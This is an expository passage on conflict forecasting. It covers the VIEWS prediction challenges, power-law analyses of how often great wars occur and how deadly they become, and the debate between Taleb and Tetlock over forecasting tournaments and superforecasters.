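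Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, who built the Munich models, report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) that the models ranked first among all the entries for cells by the end of the test year. This does not settle whether they overtook Conflictology, which was a benchmark and not an entry. The organisers had planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025, but PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to the project's funders, lists only the article that described the challenge and refers readers to an online leaderboard for the scores.

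The test year suited a method that copies the past, because Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had some of the highest death tolls, were already at war when the teams submitted their forecasts. The organisers' scores for earlier years show how Conflictology does when the conflicts with the highest death tolls are not already under way. The table gives the average CRPS for countries.

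| Year | Always zero | Repeat the last month with data | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

The "always zero" column also shows the average number of deaths per country-month, because the score of a zero forecast is the number of people killed. Conflictology's error was 60% lower than that of "always zero" in 2019 but slightly higher in 2022. Its 2022 forecasts used data from November 2020 to October 2021, which included heavy fighting in Afghanistan, where the war ended in August 2021, and little in Ukraine. Repeating the last month's deaths probably scored so badly in 2023 because of Ethiopia. The last month with data was October 2022, one of the bloodiest of the war there,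 and the two sides signed a peace agreement in November.

### Why new wars are the hardest to forecast

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who were on one of the 13 teams, call forecasting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. Recent violence is the best predictor of violence, but a peaceful country has none. Most other predictors, such as infant mortality or terrain, hardly change from month to month. Their team tried to improve these forecasts with news coverage, adding 15 topics from a large collection of articles to each country's history of conflict.

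Wars in peaceful countries are also hard to forecast because they are rare. Suppose 30 countries with recent wars each have a 40% chance of war next year, and 120 peaceful ones each have a 0.5% chance. A model that flags only the 30 will catch 12 of the 12.6 expected wars and look excellent, but it will miss every outbreak in the peaceful group, about one every 20 months. Even a model as accurate in that group as the Task Force's was in its 1995–2004 test would be right in only about 2% of its warnings there.

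Researchers usually train models to minimize average error on past data, which makes this worse. If the error is the absolute difference in deaths, the best single forecast is the median, which is zero wherever the chance of any deaths is below 50%. If the errors are squared, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. A 0.5% chance of 1,000 deaths, and otherwise none, then gives a forecast of five, which readers are unlikely to see as a warning.

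Most of the total error also comes from wars that are already under way. Ukraine had about 4,800 deaths a month in the year to July 2025, so a forecast that is off by 10% has an error of 480 deaths. Missing an outbreak that kills 100 people is an error of 100, and when errors are squared, the error for Ukraine counts 23 times as much. Someone who wants a better score should therefore work on the forecasts for the biggest wars.

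Mittermaier and colleagues partly avoided this by splitting the task between two models. One estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell, and the other estimates the number of deaths if there are any. They tuned the first on the area under the precision-recall curve, which ignores correctly forecast zeros and is unaffected by the size of a war. But their models were still better at predicting where people would die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the forecast's random draws were zero in a year when a significant number of people died.

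They also ran into the same problem as in the worked example. Their models always allow a small chance of violence, so the models scored slightly worse than "always zero" in the many countries that stayed peaceful. When they ranked their main model against five benchmarks in each country and averaged the ranks, it came fifth of six on the CRPS. It came first when they counted only countries that had some violence in the year.

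### Ethiopia in 2020 and Ukraine in 2022

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, the second month of the first competition. The forecasts in Hegre (2020), an account of the VIEWS system, showed near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and some signs of lower risk in Cameroon and Mozambique. They did not single out Ethiopia. Ukraine was outside the system's original area, and the cell forecasts still did not cover it in the second competition.

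In the second competition, forecasts for 2021 used data up to October 2020, just before the Tigray war began, and forecasts for 2022 used data up to October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neither Ethiopia nor Ukraine had been entirely peaceful, but the monthly death tolls that Conflictology copied for Ukraine were far below the thousands who died each month in 2022. US agencies predicted the invasion because they were watching Russian troops gather, but the organisers' data did not include troop movements.

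These two wars dominated the scores. Nine of the ten country-months with the largest errors for "always zero" between 2018 and 2023 were in Ethiopia or Ukraine, and the tenth was Yemen in November 2021. The effect is just as clear in the cell forecasts for Africa and the Middle East, which exclude Ukraine. Mittermaier and colleagues' main model beat "always zero" by 10–12% on the CRPS in 2018, 2019 and 2020, but by only 1.6% in 2021 and 0.9% in 2022. Its absolute advantage was about the same every year, between 0.009 and 0.015 points per cell. The percentages fell because a few enormous battles that the model had not forecast made up nearly all of the total error, not because it had become worse at forecasting ordinary violence.

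For this reason, differences in average scores between years reflect the severity of the wars more than the skill of the forecasters. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their model's yearly CRPS had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the number of deaths. They used simulated data to check whether small differences between models mattered. Moving a tenth of the correct forecasts to the wrong cells worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. By that measure, their model's average lead of 0.007 over the best benchmark would be equivalent to placing about 3–4% more of the violence correctly, a modest but real improvement.

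### New methods in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to get more out of the history of conflict itself. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a single neural network that uses only past violence across space and time. It beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, for all three types of violence, although VIEWS also had data on politics, the economy and protest. This suggests that the extra data added little, or that the older models used them badly. But VIEWS has since replaced its 2020 models. A method that uses only past violence also has no data to work from in a country that has had none.

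Forecasts also tend to spread risk over too wide an area. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) presents ShapeFinder, which finds past episodes with a similar pattern in space and time and bases its forecast on what followed them. For the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells and ShapeFinder in each of 8, while 7 cells actually had that many. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. This is a single example, and the number of cells does not show whether ShapeFinder chose the right ones.

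*Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep a forecast's stated uncertainty accurate even if the model of war is wrong. The method divides a country's history into states, such as war or escalation, and produces a set of possible futures that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. To decide whether a future belongs in the set, the algorithm adds it to the end of the country's record, cuts the whole sequence into blocks and shuffles them. It rejects the future if the original ending looks much stranger than the endings of the shuffled versions.

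The method fails for the many countries whose records contain only one state. Suppose a country has always been at peace and the forecast is one step ahead. If the proposed future is more peace, every shuffled version is identical, and if it is war, there is nothing to shuffle. In both cases the algorithm has to decide with a random number, so it accepts war exactly as often as peace. An ordinary statistical model of the same record makes the opposite error and estimates the chance of war as zero, because the country has never left the state of peace. Neither answer is useful to a government, and a better one has to come from other countries' histories or from a different kind of data.

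### How predictable conflict is

In 2017 the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann asked in a *Science* essay whether it was time to adjust expectations of conflict prediction. Mittermaier and colleagues cite the essay for two of the main difficulties, which are that data on many political and economic risks vary in quality and that changes in local or world politics can make past patterns a poor guide. Thomas Chadefaux went further the same year and questioned whether conflict is systematic enough to predict at all. He later helped build one of the entries in the 2023/24 challenge.

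Vesco and colleagues answered this kind of doubt with the results of the first competition. Some models beat the baseline when forecasting events that had not yet happened, which would have been impossible if conflict were wholly unpredictable. Vesco and colleagues concluded that there is a signal at the scale of months, but that the inherent uncertainty of conflict probably limits how good the forecasts can get.

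The second competition supports their view that a signal exists. For countries, Conflictology's average error in 2018–2023 was 13% smaller than that of "always zero". For grid cells, the Munich team's main model beat "always zero" in each of the six years, though by only about 3% on average. But most of that signal comes from wars already under way. The competitions have produced much less evidence that anyone can forecast new wars, and Cederman and Weidmann's doubts are mostly about those.

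It is also hard to know how much of the remaining error could ever be removed. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that some of the apparent randomness may come from missing data, for example on the intentions of armed groups or on killings that no journalist reported. Local records often include violence that the global databases miss. Better data would help with this part of the error, but not with the part that depends on decisions leaders have yet to make.

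### Who uses the forecasts

PRIO says the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, but that it rarely learns how because the subject is politically sensitive. In 2025, about 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS data from the UN's humanitarian data platform. Canada's defence ministry launched its own forecasting competition in 2024, with VIEWS as a technical partner.

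The most concrete plan for using the VIEWS forecasts is insurance against food crises caused by conflict, which VIEWS is developing with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The insurance would pay out automatically when an index that uses the forecasts crosses a set level, so that money could arrive before a famine. Since the forecasts are most reliable where there is already fighting, the insurance would probably work better for a war that is getting worse than for one that is about to begin.

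## Whether great wars have become less likely

The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle, about 2,100 times as many. Wars of that size also destroy institutions. Four empires fell during or soon after the First World War. People forecasting collapse want to know how likely another such war is, but they have very few past examples to learn from.

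The great powers have not fought a great war since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it was part of a lasting decline in many kinds of violence. Pinker's critics include Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study extreme risks, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. They accept that deaths in battle have fallen since 1945, as Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm*, but they think a run of luck could explain the fall.

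### Richardson's law

The debate goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War. Richardson collected records of "deadly quarrels", from murders to world wars, and found two regularities in the wars between 1820 and 1945. Wars broke out at random but at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Their sizes followed a power law. For wars above some minimum size *x*_min, the probability that a war kills at least *x* people is

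P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α−1)

*Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) reports that Richardson put the power-law exponent α at about 1.5 for quarrels with more than 1,000 dead and about 2.4 for smaller ones. With α at 1.5, a war ten times deadlier is only about three times rarer (10^0.5 = 3.2), and one a hundred times deadlier is ten times rarer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this kind of distribution with human height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 cm tall.

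When α is below 2, the average has no finite value. At α = 1.5, wars that kill between 100,000 and a million people are about a third as common as wars that kill between 10,000 and 100,000, but ten times deadlier, so they add about three times as much to the average. Each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as much again, so the average grows without limit unless there is a maximum number of people a war can kill. With a maximum of *H*, the average is √(*x*_min × *H*). For wars that kill at least 7,000 people and a maximum of 8 billion, that is about 7.5 million, although half of such wars kill fewer than 28,000. With a maximum of 80 million, the average is only about 750,000. The average therefore depends heavily on the size of the worst possible war, which nobody has seen.

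Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that standard statistics are unsuitable for studying war deaths because the deaths follow a power law. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a summary of the book's argument, explains that the usual tests assume averages become steady as the sample grows, which does not happen with such data. Pinker had also accepted the power law. He considered a war that kills 100 million people extremely unlikely but not "astronomically unlikely".

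### Clauset's test

Clauset's 2018 study used the Correlates of War list of 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate. A power law with an exponent α of 1.53 ± 0.07 fitted the death tolls of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths. To check the fit, Clauset generated many artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve, and 78% of them matched the curve less well than the real wars did.

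Clauset then asked whether the long peace would be surprising if nothing had changed. Each simulation kept the dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. "Large" wars were the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average years between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 |
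| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 |

In 62% of the simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years was at least as peaceful as 1940–2003. In 11%, some stretch of 27 years was at least as violent as the era of the world wars.

This test asks whether such a peace could turn up anywhere in 180 years, which is more likely than one turning up after 1945 in particular. The Correlates of War list has 38 interstate wars since 1946. If the chance of a war being large had stayed at a quarter, we would expect nine or ten large ones, and five or fewer only about 6% of the time. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat made a related objection, that concluding nothing changed requires comparing the periods before and after the war. But scholars chose 1945 because they already knew that a huge war had ended then, so the 6% figure overstates the evidence for a change, while the 62% figure probably understates it.

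To estimate how long the peace would have to last to show that large wars had become less likely, Clauset simulated new wars at the historical rate and compared them with a future in which large wars continued at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years. The two became statistically distinguishable only after about 100 more years, or a few decades sooner if no large wars occurred after 2003. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset put the wait at 100 to 140 years and thought that a model with information about who fought whom, and why, might shorten it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is well above the threshold for a large war. Between 2004 and 2026, about two such wars would be expected at the post-war rate and nearly four at the pre-1940 rate. A single one fits the post-war rate better, but two decades are too short to show whether the rate has changed.

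If the frequency and severity of wars have not changed, Clauset estimates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years. A rough calculation gives 37%. A century has about 52 wars, of which 28 kill at least 7,061 people, and about 1.6% of those 28 should reach the Second World War's 16.6 million deaths. That makes 0.46 such wars per century, or a 37% chance of at least one. The result is sensitive to the power-law exponent α, which is uncertain. The 1.6% share rises to 2.8% if α is 1.46 and falls to 0.9% if α is 1.60.

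### Limits to deaths, and unreliable counts

Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) went back much further, to 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. It also counted the killings under Stalin and Mao. Its exponent is equivalent to an α of about 1.6 or 1.7 on Clauset's scale. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives α as 0.4 to 0.7 because it uses the exponent in the formula for P(X ≥ x), which is one less than Clauset's α.

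Taken literally, such a tail has an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this in three steps:

1. They transformed each death toll *Y* into *L* − *H* × log[(*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)], where *L* is the smallest toll considered and *H* is the world's population, 7.2 billion. This hardly changes a toll of 70 million, but turns 3.6 billion into about 5 billion and stretches the tolls just below 7.2 billion towards infinity.
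2. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the transformed numbers, which have no upper limit.
3. They converted the curve back into real deaths and calculated its average, which is now finite. They call it the "shadow mean".

Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, after scaling every toll to today's population, the average recorded toll was 18 million. The shadow mean, an estimate that allows for wars deadlier than any on record, was 37 million. The recorded average is too low because the rarest and deadliest wars are usually missing from any record. However, the estimate assumes that the same curve holds all the way up to a war that kills everyone. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19% of the people then alive.

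Ancient death tolls are also unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million. Historians long relied on the fall in the tax census, but part of that fall may mean that fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb therefore drew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, refitted the curve, and found that the exponent barely changed. It also changed little when they randomly dropped up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. An error of a factor of three matters little when the tolls differ by factors of thousands. But these tests support only the shape of the curve, and a comparison between eras could still be wrong if historians exaggerated ancient tolls more than modern ones.

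Conflicts like these are far apart, as the table shows. The last column assumes that they arrive at a constant rate.

| Deaths of at least | Average years between conflicts | Chance of 60 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34 | 17% |
| 5 million | 93 | 52% |
| 10 million | 133 | 64% |
| 50 million | 346 | 84% |

Cirillo and Taleb wrote that these data are not evidence for or against a change in the risk of war. Later in the paper they made the stronger claim that humanity had been "as violent as usual" for at least 500 years. They had found no trend, but a modest decline in the largest wars would be hard to detect because there have been so few.

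### Studies that find a change

Some researchers looked for dates when the pattern of wars shifted. Their algorithms divide the record into periods with different distributions of deaths, and apply a penalty for each division to avoid splitting the record at every fluctuation. Fagan and colleagues used two penalties and trusted the dates found under both. In the full Correlates of War data, which include civil and colonial wars, these dates were 1913 and 1946. When they divided deaths by world population, the dates were less clear, and in a second data set the best-supported date was 1994.

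These results support the long peace hypothesis, but mainly by identifying 1910–1950 as unusually violent. If that period was an exception, the decades after it may be a return to nineteenth-century conditions, which preceded two world wars.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (*Statistical sightings of better angels*, 2020) analysed the same number of interstate wars as Clauset but modelled the full range of war sizes, not just the largest. They estimated that a change most likely came in 1950, when the Korean War began. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between the periods before and after was clear.

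Work in 2026 has tried to sharpen such estimates with outside information. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds data on how often books use certain words related to war, an idea from Pinker. The method relies on the strong assumption that writing about war and deaths in war changed at the same moment. *Pi-Change* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts with 1914 and 1939 as likely dates of change, and its results also fit a long peace or a "great violence". But the analysis uses wars up to 2007, so it adds no new evidence about the largest wars.

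Spagat and colleagues object that the Correlates of War list of interstate wars makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and so hides a later decline. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the list counts a war only if Britain or France recognised the countries on both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also omits the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. They used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, and found that wars began much less often after 1950. The decline remained when they kept only wars above the median size, and was stronger when they counted deaths per 100,000 people in the world.

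Clauset prefers to measure wars by total deaths rather than deaths per capita, because dividing by world population assumes that everyone alive adds equally to the violence of any war, so that population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Because the population has grown so much, dividing by it almost always produces a downward trend. But estimating the average person's risk of dying in a war requires dividing by population.

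Clauset and Spagat could both be right. Ordinary wars are common enough to reveal a fall in their rate, but the largest are too rare to reveal a change in how often wars become enormous. If wars now begin half as often but escalate as before, Clauset's 43% chance per century becomes about 25%. Braumoeller, as quoted in Spagat's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023), saw no evidence that the mechanism of escalation had changed, and so thought a war deadlier than either world war could well occur within a reader's lifetime.

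### Nuclear weapons, trade and the lessons of Korea

Statistics cannot explain why the risk of great wars might have fallen. Spagat and colleagues think the Korean War changed how leaders behaved. Each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed after heavy losses, and the war came close to becoming nuclear. Afterwards, the United States, the Soviet Union and China competed fiercely but broadly accepted each other's territory. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, American planners had hardly thought about fighting a limited war before Korea.

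Clauset told Pacific Standard that nuclear weapons had evidently not changed how often wars begin or how large they become. His results don't fully support this claim, because they rule out only a dramatic change. Nuclear weapons could also make great-power wars rarer but the worst of them deadlier. The record would then look more peaceful until the first nuclear war, even if expected deaths had risen.

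Trade, alliances and democracy may also have made great wars less likely, and Clauset accepts there is substantial evidence that some of them reduce the risk of war. But alliances can break up, democracies can become autocracies, and economic ties can provoke the nationalism that makes wars more likely. A forecaster who relies on these causes has to forecast whether they will last.

### Which past wars belong together

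Choosing a reference class is as hard here as it was for state failure. Clauset left out civil wars because they have different causes and fewer very large cases. He suggests that the worldwide rate of interstate war stayed about the same because war became rarer among European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. If so, the worldwide rate would be a poor guide to the risk of a war between, say, France and Germany.

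Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, looked at pairs of states instead. The time between the end of one conflict and the start of the next in the same pair followed a power law. This means the risk of a new conflict falls the longer the peace lasts, whereas it would stay the same if conflicts began at a constant rate. A long peace between two old enemies is therefore better evidence about their risk of war than a long peace worldwide is about the risk of a great war. Some of the power-law pattern may arise because the data mix pairs that fight often with pairs that rarely do.

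*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how wars become large by dividing each year's deaths in a war by the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. In any further year of fighting, a war's yearly deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Falls of the same size were about as likely. Only the largest civil wars tended to become less deadly, perhaps because rebels run short of people and money before governments do.

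They then simulated wars by drawing a length, a death toll for the first year and a random ratio for each later year. The simulated civil wars closely matched the historical ones in size. For interstate wars, they multiplied the first-year toll by 20, removed the tendency to calm down and drew two ratios a year, and again got a close match. The interstate result is less secure, because they tried several versions and had yearly data on only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year. Versions without escalation produced too few large interstate wars.

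If great wars grow out of ordinary ones in this way, their final size is largely unpredictable when they begin. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States, the model's most common result was about 10,000 battle deaths, but most of its forecasts fell between 1,000 and 1 million.

### Fits to the wars in Yemen and Syria

Power laws also describe the sizes of individual attacks within a war, but with a larger exponent, usually near 2.5. In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) tried to reconcile that exponent with the exponent of 1.5 for whole wars. The usual explanation for 2.5 is a model in which groups of fighters keep merging and scattering, and larger groups kill more people. The exponent falls towards 1.5 if large groups hold together well and rises towards 3.5 if they break up easily.

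*Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (Abdou and Johnson, 2026) estimates the exponent for fatal events in both countries. The last column comes from the formula for P(X ≥ x).

| Period | α | How many times rarer is an event ten times deadlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen, January–February 2023 | 3.04 | 109 |
| Yemen, February 2023–January 2025 | 3.27 | 188 |
| Yemen, January–April 2025 | 2.93 | 84 |
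| Yemen, April–July 2025 | 2.48 | 30 |
| Yemen, from mid-July 2025 | 3.50 | 316 |
| Syria, September–November 2024 | 2.91 | 82 |
| Syria, November 2024–March 2025 | 2.89 | 77 |
| Syria, March–July 2025 | 2.59 | 39 |
| Syria, from mid-July 2025 | 3.50 | 315 |

In both countries the exponent fell during a bloody part of 2025, when very deadly events became relatively more common. Abdou and Johnson suggest that a falling exponent might serve as an early warning, but stress that they have not tested it as a forecast. They chose the periods around events they already knew about, and by their own rough test the power law fitted acceptably in only one of the nine, Syria from November 2024 to March 2025. Assad fell in that period, but the exponent was almost the same as before and dropped only afterwards, so it would not have warned of the collapse.

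### What a quiet run is worth

Clauset's long-run average for wars as deadly as the Second World War is one every 161 years. Suppose a forecaster in 1945 thought the risk was equally likely to stay at that average or fall to a tenth of it. The chance of no such war by 2026 would be 60% if the risk stayed the same and 95% if it fell. After 81 years without one, the forecaster should therefore raise the probability that the risk fell only from 50% to 61%. More than 500 years would have to pass after 1945 without such a war before a fall was 20 times as likely as no change.

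A forecaster can learn more from smaller wars, which are frequent enough to give useful counts, and from the causes of peace, but must then assume that what holds for small wars also holds for great ones. Taleb objects to forecasting tournaments for a similar reason, since a yes-or-no question about whether a war will happen leaves out how many people it might kill.

Scoring forecasts would not settle the disagreement either. The chance of a war on that scale in the next ten years is about 5.5% if the risk is unchanged and about 0.6% if it has fallen tenfold. If no such war occurs, the Brier scores of the two forecasts will differ by only 0.003.

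## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Nobody will be able to score forecasts of the next world war for a long time, but researchers have scored forecasts on hundreds of smaller questions about world politics. The best-known test is a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. It showed that some people are consistently better forecasters than others. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose team won the tournament, and Nassim Taleb disagree about whether that skill is any use against disasters.

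### How the tournament worked

Five university-based research groups competed. The intelligence community chose the questions, which ranged from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea and leadership changes in Zimbabwe. Each group recruited its own forecasters and combined their answers as it saw fit.

Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, also used the tournament to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Volunteers gave a probability for each event, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They could revise it until the question closed, which took 102 days on average. The project paid them a flat fee and showed the best scores on leader boards.

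It used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no", so scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way.

In the first year the team randomly assigned about 2,200 people to different conditions. Some had 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others were trained to imagine scenarios or had no training. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25. Another group traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Before the second year, the team put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams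 of 12 "superforecasters". The table shows average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
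| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Untrained people working alone were at first only a little more accurate than a coin toss. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last week, when most of the news was available.

The effects of training and teamwork are fairly secure because the researchers assigned both at random. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, since it mixes their ability with the benefits of working in an elite team and being told that they were the best. Luck was not the main cause, because their scores did not slip towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had topped the first by chance.

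The group's final forecasts did better still because they combined many people's answers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that these forecasts beat the simple average of the control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%, and beat the other research groups by 40%. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets each improved the forecasts by about 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35% over plain averaging.

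Much of that statistical gain came from pushing the average away from 50%. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both clues should estimate 84%.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Many people have repeated the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. The research consultancy Arb re-examined the study behind it in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The 30% came from comparing the analysts' classified prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm. That algorithm combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, weighted them by the forecasters' records, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The researchers had picked it afterwards from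 about twenty algorithms, though they said that several others were nearly as good.

When the public forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, but a plain average of their forecasts did notably worse. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. The study is good evidence for a way of combining forecasts but weak evidence that talented amateurs know more than professionals.

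### Two forecasts of 2%

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, warned that people often confuse yes/no questions with the losses they actually face. The two later disagreed about what this meant for tournaments. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

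Critics such as Taleb object that tournaments ignore the size of events. Suppose two forecasters both give a 2% chance of war between two countries next year, but one expects such a war to kill about 10,000 people and the other expects a million. Their expected losses are 200 and 20,000 deaths, but a tournament will give them the same score whatever happens. Taleb's historical example, in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, is the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw 20 million dead. The same paper describes how Morgan Stanley correctly predicted the subprime crisis but bet on a small fall in prices, and lost billions when the fall was large.

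Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the point in a formula. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a loss greater than *x*, the expected loss from events above a threshold *K* is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + the sum (integral) of *P*(*x*) over all *x* above *K*

A yes/no forecast supplies *P*(*K*), which gives the first term. The second term covers how far the loss goes beyond the threshold. For a bell curve it is small when *K* is large, but for a heavy tail it can be much larger than the first. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argued that there is no typical "collapse" under a heavy tail, and compared yes/no forecasts of collapse to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill".

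Taleb also calculated how a small error in a probability can produce a much larger error in the expected loss. In the 2% example from his working paper, losses follow a power law and the threshold is about 24 times the smallest loss. Changing the power law's exponent so that the chance of passing the threshold rose from 2% to 4% increased the expected loss above the threshold by a factor of 37. The higher probability accounted for a factor of two, and the rest came from the average size of the losses beyond the threshold, which rose from about 5 to about 100 times the threshold.

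That danger is real, but Taleb's example is close to the worst case, because the new exponent is almost at the value where the average loss becomes infinite. If the exponent had stayed the same and every loss had grown in proportion, doubling the probability would only have doubled the expected loss. So a yes/no forecast can be a fair guide to the danger if wars of a given kind have become more common, but a very poor one if each war has become more likely to grow.

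### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. IARPA wanted analysts to give better answers to questions that would resolve soon enough for them to learn from the results, so it chose events that its question writers gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. A question such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow was useless for this purpose because everyone would get it right.

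They also argued that Taleb himself needs probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors want governments to take precautions against systemic disasters without waiting for evidence, but they accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. To reject those, somebody has to judge how likely each claim is. Otherwise, anyone who can describe a catastrophe could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Taleb responds by limiting precaution to risks that multiply, as infections do. This narrows the list, but a government that cannot prepare for all the remaining risks still has to rank them.

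The reply compares two kinds of decision. Better forecasters let a government catch more threats with the same number of false alarms, while a more cautious government accepts more false alarms to catch more threats. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrated this with approximate curves based on earlier tournament results:

| Share of events caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
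|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

They rightly offered this as a reason to think the two approaches are compatible. But the last row also supports Taleb's position. A government that refuses to miss anything gains little from better forecasters, because it will respond to nearly every alarm anyway.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers conceded that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could cope with extreme risks. One of the methods, an algorithm that pushes forecasts away from 50%, could even make forecasts of rare events less accurate. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn a unanimous 2% into 0.04%. If everyone said 2% simply because that was the base rate, the original forecast was right and the adjusted one is far too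 low.

In their 2023 answer, Taleb and colleagues asked what practical difference it would make to move the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Often it would make none, because both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold at which a government would act. If a preventive mission is worthwhile above a 2% risk, going from 1% to 3% changes the decision, while going from 15% to 17% does not. Nobody has shown that superforecasters are any better at estimating probabilities that low.

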